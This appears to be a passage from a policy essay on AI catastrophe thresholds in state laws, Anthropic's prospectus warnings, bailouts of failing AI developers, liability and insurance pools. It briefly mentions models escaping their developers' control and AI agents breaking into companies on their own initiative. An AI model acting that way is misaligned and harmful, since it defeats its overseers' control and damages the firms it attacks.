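Legislators can't wait for forecasters to agree, so they have defined catastrophe without deciding how likely one is. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

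A recession caused by OpenAI's bankruptcy would not count, even if shareholders lost trillions of dollars.

When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, it set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, which was higher than California's. Later amendments matched the definition to California's. An Illinois bill introduced in 2026, SB 3444, used the original New York threshold to limit developers' liability, and would have protected them for harms above it if they met certain conditions. California uses its threshold to determine which risks a developer has to plan for.

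All of these thresholds are far lower than those in the surveys. An incident that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition, while the forecasting panel's larger question required more than 800 million deaths. It helps to know which definition a developer is using when it writes that a model poses "catastrophic risk".

### Anthropic's prospectus and its critics

A speaker's interests matter more when evidence is scarce, because the audience has to rely on the speaker's judgement. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus, about 28%, to risk factors. SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some people in its organisation share this concern.

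A company has good legal reasons to include such a sentence in its prospectus. American investors can sue a company, its directors and its banks if a prospectus leaves out an important risk, but they can rarely sue over a warning that turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that leaving out a warning will cost the company $5 billion in lawsuits. Including it is then worth $500,000, far more than a lawyer would charge to write it. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The warning therefore shows little more than that Anthropic's lawyers think the chance of disaster isn't zero.

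Anthropic may also gain customers by appearing careful, since it presents itself as the responsible AI company. But it has reasons to say less about the dangers of AI. As it acknowledges in the filing, people who sue it could quote its statements about them, and an estimate like Amodei's 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity might put off investors.

Mowshowitz complains that the company's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Hubinger has been blunter in public, writing that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI.

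Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, says the filing covers how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but not how it could harm everyone else. For example, it mentions people's overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of skills that may result. He wants the company to publish a second document about risks to the public. Chakravorti also has an interest, because he created the register of AI harms that he recommends as a source for that document.

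Both criticisms seem fair, but Chakravorti's is about the purpose of a prospectus, which is to tell investors how they might lose money. An accident that hurt thousands of people but left Anthropic's profits intact would therefore hardly belong in one.

### Everyone else has interests too

Eisman told David Lin, in an interview reported by Benzinga, that he still owned shares in Nvidia and other technology companies, although fewer than before. He would lose money if investors took his warning seriously, which makes it more credible. But he also has a podcast, and dramatic warnings attract listeners. Zitron sells a paid newsletter to readers who want criticism of AI companies, so he would risk losing subscribers if he concluded that OpenAI was healthy.

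Rival developers can gain from each other's troubles. Anthropic and Google would both win customers if businesses came to see OpenAI as unsafe or close to bankruptcy. Large developers may also support safety rules partly because smaller competitors would find it harder to afford compliance.

Campaigners need attention and donations. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, has recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI companies and published 12 of them. It admits that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

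A vested interest is a reason to give someone's opinion less weight, but it doesn't change evidence that others can check. OpenAI's losses are the same size whether Zitron or Altman reports them. Opinions deserve the most weight when they go against the speaker's own interests, as when an employee criticises their employer.

### Grading two claims

The table applies six questions to Eisman's August claim that if OpenAI failed tomorrow, the American economy "would go into an immediate recession", and to the sentence in Anthropic's prospectus.

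| Question | Eisman | Anthropic's prospectus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What would happen, and when? | A recession, immediately after OpenAI fails | Catastrophic or existential harm, with no size or date |
| How likely is it? | He doesn't predict that OpenAI will fail, but sounds fairly sure of what would follow | No figure |
| What evidence is there for each step? | Past slumps show how lost orders and falling shares hurt an economy. Nobody knows whether OpenAI's rivals would stop investing | Agents have broken into companies, but no AI system has caused mass deaths |
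| What might have happened anyway? | A wider slump could cause both the bankruptcy and the recession | Another developer might build an equally dangerous system |
| What would prove it wrong? | OpenAI fails and the economy keeps growing | Almost nothing, because a risk can be real and never come true |
| What does the speaker gain or lose? | He gains an audience, but his shares would fall | Anthropic gains legal protection and a careful reputation, but might frighten some investors |

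Eisman's claim is more useful as a forecast because events could refute it. The word "immediate" is probably wrong, because suppliers are slow to cancel buildings. Webull's *'Big Short' Investor Steve Eisman Says AI Has 'No Moats'* also reports his own view that people switch freely between chatbots, which suggests that users would cope with losing ChatGPT.

Anthropic's sentence is almost certainly true, but only because the company claims so little in it. A regulator deciding whether to let Anthropic train its next model would need to know which disaster the company has in mind, how likely it thinks that disaster is, and what test result would make the company stop.

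## Who should bear the loss, and should a failing developer be rescued?

Governments may have to decide who pays for a developer's failure long before forecasters agree on how likely that failure is. Normally the owners lose their money first and the lenders next. In a government rescue, taxpayers take on some of that loss. If a faulty model has hurt people and the company can't compensate them, the victims bear their own losses.

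### The backstop episode

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the American government could provide a "backstop", or guarantee, for the money OpenAI would borrow to build data centres. The company had committed itself to spending $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected revenue of $13 billion that year. A guarantee would let it borrow more at lower interest rates, Friar explained, according to Cafetech in English's *Has OpenAI become too big to fail ?*

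She quickly withdrew the remark, saying she had misspoken. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout the next day. He said the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that "if one fails, others will take its place." Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He added that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories.

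Less than three weeks later, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that "We can't afford to go backwards", as quoted in the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. The two statements are compatible, because he had ruled out rescuing a company, not the industry. But a government under pressure to save OpenAI would probably use his later argument.

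Altman has since offered the American government a 5% stake in OpenAI, according to Naked Capitalism's *Will the Trump Admin Buy Into OpenAI & Save Softbank?* (2026). The stake would be worth about $62 billion at the company's latest valuation. It would give taxpayers a share of any profits, but also give the government a reason to keep OpenAI from failing. In June 2026, after leaving his post, Sacks warned against nationalisation, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (2026).

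### Profiting from a rescue that never comes

Suppose a safe loan pays 4%, and a developer has a 10% chance of defaulting within a year and repaying nothing. Lenders need to charge the developer about 15.6% interest to earn the same return on average, but only about 9.5% if they expect the government to repay them in half of those defaults.

Cheaper borrowing also changes what the developer builds. A data centre that returns 12% a year is a bad investment if the developer borrows at 15.6%, but a good one if it borrows at 9.5%. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss.

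Lenders don't seem to be counting on a rescue. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt, which depends heavily on OpenAI's survival, has risen sharply over the past year, and it probably would have risen less if lenders expected one. OpenAI has borrowed very little, so any moral hazard would mostly affect its suppliers and their lenders.

Leicht thinks OpenAI wants to be seen as too big to fail more than it wants a bailout, which might not restore investors' trust anyway. A government that fears a stock market crash is less likely to stop helping AI companies with permits, energy supplies and copyright rules. Investors and foreign governments are also more willing to sign deals with a company they think Washington would save. Friar's remark damaged this strategy because it forced the White House to rule out a rescue. Critics then began to treat unrelated requests, such as tax credits for the AI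 supply chain, as attempts to get a bailout.

Leicht also doubts that a rescue would happen. Governments usually save companies that employ many people or that the armed forces need, such as the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees when the Open Markets Institute counted them, while General Motors had 242,000 in 2008. A crash would weaken the strategic argument for a rescue, because voters would ask why such an important technology had missed its revenue targets.

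He found it hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's failure. That view was more plausible in late 2025 than it is now, when Anthropic has higher sales than OpenAI and a stock market listing.

### What would public money be for?

Supporters of a rescue could argue that the United States must not fall behind China. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, replies that chatbots and agents make too many mistakes for military use. It cites war games in which commanders relied too heavily on flawed advice from AI. If some military uses prove valuable, it says, the government can pay for research on them directly.

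The claim that these models have little strategic value has become harder to defend since the institute published its report in May 2026. The government has since restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for dangerous hacking ability. But the institute's conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because the government could help another American company take over OpenAI's models and staff without saving OpenAI's shareholders.

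Keeping the service running is a better reason to spend public money, and it would cost much less than a full rescue. OpenAI's customers pay it about $4 billion a month. If serving them cost $5 billion a month once training had stopped, the government could keep the models running for six months by covering the shortfall, which would total about $6 billion. That is less than 1% of OpenAI's computing commitments.

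### Ways to let a developer fail

Suppose a failed developer owes $40 billion. A buyer would pay $25 billion for the company while its service is still running, but only $10 billion once the service has stopped and the staff have left. Keeping the service running until the sale would cost $3 billion more than customers pay.

| What happens | Creditors receive | Shareholders receive | Public money |
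| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bankruptcy, and a private lender keeps the service running | $22 billion | Nothing | None |
| Bankruptcy, and the service stops | $10 billion | Nothing | None |
| The government keeps the service running until the sale | $22 billion | Nothing | $3 billion, repaid from the sale |
| The government pays the debts and the owners stay | $40 billion | A company worth $25 billion | $40 billion |

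Ordinary bankruptcy works well in this example if somebody lends the $3 billion in time. Private lenders should want to, because they would be repaid before the existing creditors. They might still refuse during a panic, or if they can't work out within a few days what the service costs to run.

A plan written in advance would settle that question for them. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest American banks have had to write plans, known as living wills, for closing without a bailout. Regulators can reject a weak plan, and in 2016 they found those of five big banks not credible. An AI developer's plan could list the contracts needed to serve its customers, specify who would guard the weights, and set aside pay for the staff who watch for misuse. Britain already requires something similar of the cloud companies it has designated as critical.

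Governments don't always use these plans. Credit Suisse had prepared for an orderly closure, but in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over, with public guarantees, because they feared that carrying out the plan would spread panic. An AI developer has no depositors who could all withdraw their money, so its plan would be easier to carry out.

Planning also makes a government's refusal to rescue a developer more believable. If the only alternative to a bailout is chaos, lenders will expect the government to give in, whatever it has promised. In Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash*, policy researcher Asad Ramzanali makes a related case for preparing laws before a crash.

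Temporary public operation would help if no private lender came forward. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, the British government paid to keep it running for just over a year, until Octopus Energy took over its customers. Running a chatbot would be more delicate than supplying electricity, because the government might gain access to people's private conversations and would have to decide what the model may do. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons shows how contentious those decisions can be. Appointing a manager through the courts could limit ministers' involvement.

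Governments can also help people hurt by the failure without paying the developer's owners or lenders. For $10 billion, a government could give $20,000 each to 500,000 people who lost their jobs, many of them builders. It could also guarantee loans to healthy firms that can't refinance because lenders have panicked.

Rescue money may not reach the people it is meant to help. During the pandemic, the American government lent small businesses about $800 billion and later forgave most of the loans, on condition that the businesses kept paying their staff. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

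### The Open Markets reports

*No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by the lawyer Matthew Scherer, opposes any rescue of AI companies. Scherer argues that bankruptcy courts can handle their failures because AI companies, unlike banks, don't hold other people's savings. For banks and other financial firms, he supports "speed bankruptcy", in which creditors immediately take ownership of an insolvent firm instead of waiting months for a court. He would help pensioners, electricity customers and insurance policyholders directly. He also notes that American airlines received public money after the attacks of September 2001, but most of the large ones still went bankrupt or sold themselves to rivals later.

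Scherer defines bailouts broadly. Following the legal scholar Cheryl Block, he separates overt bailouts, such as loans and guarantees, from covert ones, in which the government relaxes a rule. His example of a covert bailout, in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), is letting a dominant company buy a struggling competitor. He would therefore stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI or Anthropic cheaply after a crash.

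A second report, written with the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, followed in October 2026. It says that failing AI firms should never receive government support to stay in business and should close through an orderly legal process, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Will Pay a High Price'*. It also calls for aid to workers and households. Progressive members of the House of Representatives have drafted a resolution along similar lines, which would also rule out "exceptional regulatory support", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*.

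Some of Scherer's premises are open to challenge. Scherer says that AI companies are not systemically important. But Common Dreams' *Despite Trump's Demand for AI Investment* reports that the news outlet NOTUS obtained a draft report by career Treasury analysts and summarised it as finding that these firms "pose significant risk to the entire system" if, for example, they miss productivity goals. Scherer also describes the industry as wildly unprofitable, whereas Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Like Scherer, Leicht doesn't want taxpayers to carry OpenAI's business risks, but thinks the government should still reduce the risks of building AI infrastructure in general.

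The ban on sales to the giants could also hurt creditors and customers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have the computers to run a failed developer's models, and few other bidders do. If their exclusion cut the price in the example above from $25 billion to $15 billion, creditors would lose another $10 billion. If nobody else could run the service, customers would lose it. A regulator could limit the damage to competition by letting a giant run the service for a year while other bidders prepare.

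### When the damage exceeds the company

When a company goes bankrupt, the losses can be left to the people who chose to invest in it or lend to it. But a faulty model may harm people who never dealt with its developer. The usual remedy is to let them sue for damages, and the prospect of paying also gives the developer a reason to prevent accidents.

That reason is weak for a company close to bankruptcy, which has little left to lose. It is also weak for a rich company if the possible disaster would cost far more than the company is worth. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that size. The expected harm is $1.6 billion a year, but the owners can lose only their $2 trillion, so their expected loss is $200 million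 a year. They would have no financial reason to spend $500 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. Judges would have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, and even specialists disagree about such estimates.

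Some legislators have considered reducing liability instead. OpenAI testified for an Illinois bill with a liability shield for developers. It later told state senators that it did not support the shield and had been silent about it, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* Such a shield would be a covert bailout in Block's sense, with victims bearing the losses.

### What insurers will and won't cover

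Requiring developers to buy insurance would give victims more money to claim against, and insurers could charge careless developers more. But little cover is available. OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. It was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims itself, but a disaster could use up all of that money.

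Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may be unable to insure some AI risks at a reasonable price, or at all. It adds that even the insurance industry "in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophe, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

The companies that use AI are losing cover too. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer that files in several states is counted more than once, so the figure doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. Some new policies written for AI pay only if a named model was doing its declared job, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Those terms could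 rule out cover for damage caused by an AI agent that hacks into another company on its own initiative.

Many older insurance policies don't mention AI but might still cover AI-related losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies, so insurers have neither measured this exposure nor charged for it. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients with $10 million of cover each, and 80% of them rely equally on three developers. A flaw in one developer's model could bring claims from about 267 clients at once, totalling about $2.7 billion.

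In a July 2026 proposal, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers add up their exposure to each developer across all their policies and rehearse possible disasters. They also recommend that, for now, ordinary policies exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's developer. This would keep insurers solvent, but it would leave clients uninsured against flaws in a shared model, which they can do least to prevent.

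They therefore want other institutions to cover those losses. Frontier developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with governments covering most of the loss beyond that.

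### The nuclear scheme

American nuclear power has had a similar arrangement since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of each large nuclear site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of roughly $25 million. The country has about 95 reactors, so this pool would provide nearly $16 billion.

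The operators owe nothing beyond that total of a little over $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims. In exchange for the cap, victims can claim more easily. The money comes from the operators' cover even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, and after a serious release of radiation the operator gives up most of its legal defences.

The Price-Anderson scheme has never faced a disaster on the scale of Fukushima. The worst American nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments and legal costs, which private insurance covered. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost about $190 billion, nearly twelve times what the scheme would provide.

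Removing the cap would not by itself make the industry pay. Japanese law did not cap the liability of Tepco, which ran the Fukushima plant. Tepco couldn't afford the claims, so the government lent it money for compensation and took control of it in 2012. The Japanese public needed both the compensation and the electricity, which made it very hard to let the company fail.

An AI pool would have far fewer members. If five developers each paid $166 million, they would raise only $830 million. But OpenAI and Anthropic each hold more than $100 billion in cash, so they could afford much larger contributions. At $20 billion each, five developers would raise $100 billion, if the accident didn't also destroy their businesses. A flaw shared by all their models could do that, leaving the pool short of money when victims needed it.

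Pooling also gives competitors a reason to inspect one another. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute that sends experts from other plants to check each member's safety. AI developers would have the same financial motive, but they guard their methods from rivals much more closely than power companies do, so the inspectors would probably have to be independent. Regulators would also find it harder to keep everyone in the pool, because running an American nuclear plant requires a licence, but anyone with enough computers can run an open-weight model, wherever its developer is based.

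If taxpayers are likely to cover the worst losses, the government could charge developers for that protection in advance. For a $1 trillion guarantee, a fair yearly fee would be $100 million if the annual chance of a full payout were one in 10,000, but $10 billion if it were one in 100. OpenAI could easily afford $100 million, but $10 billion is more than a quarter of the revenue it expects in 2026.
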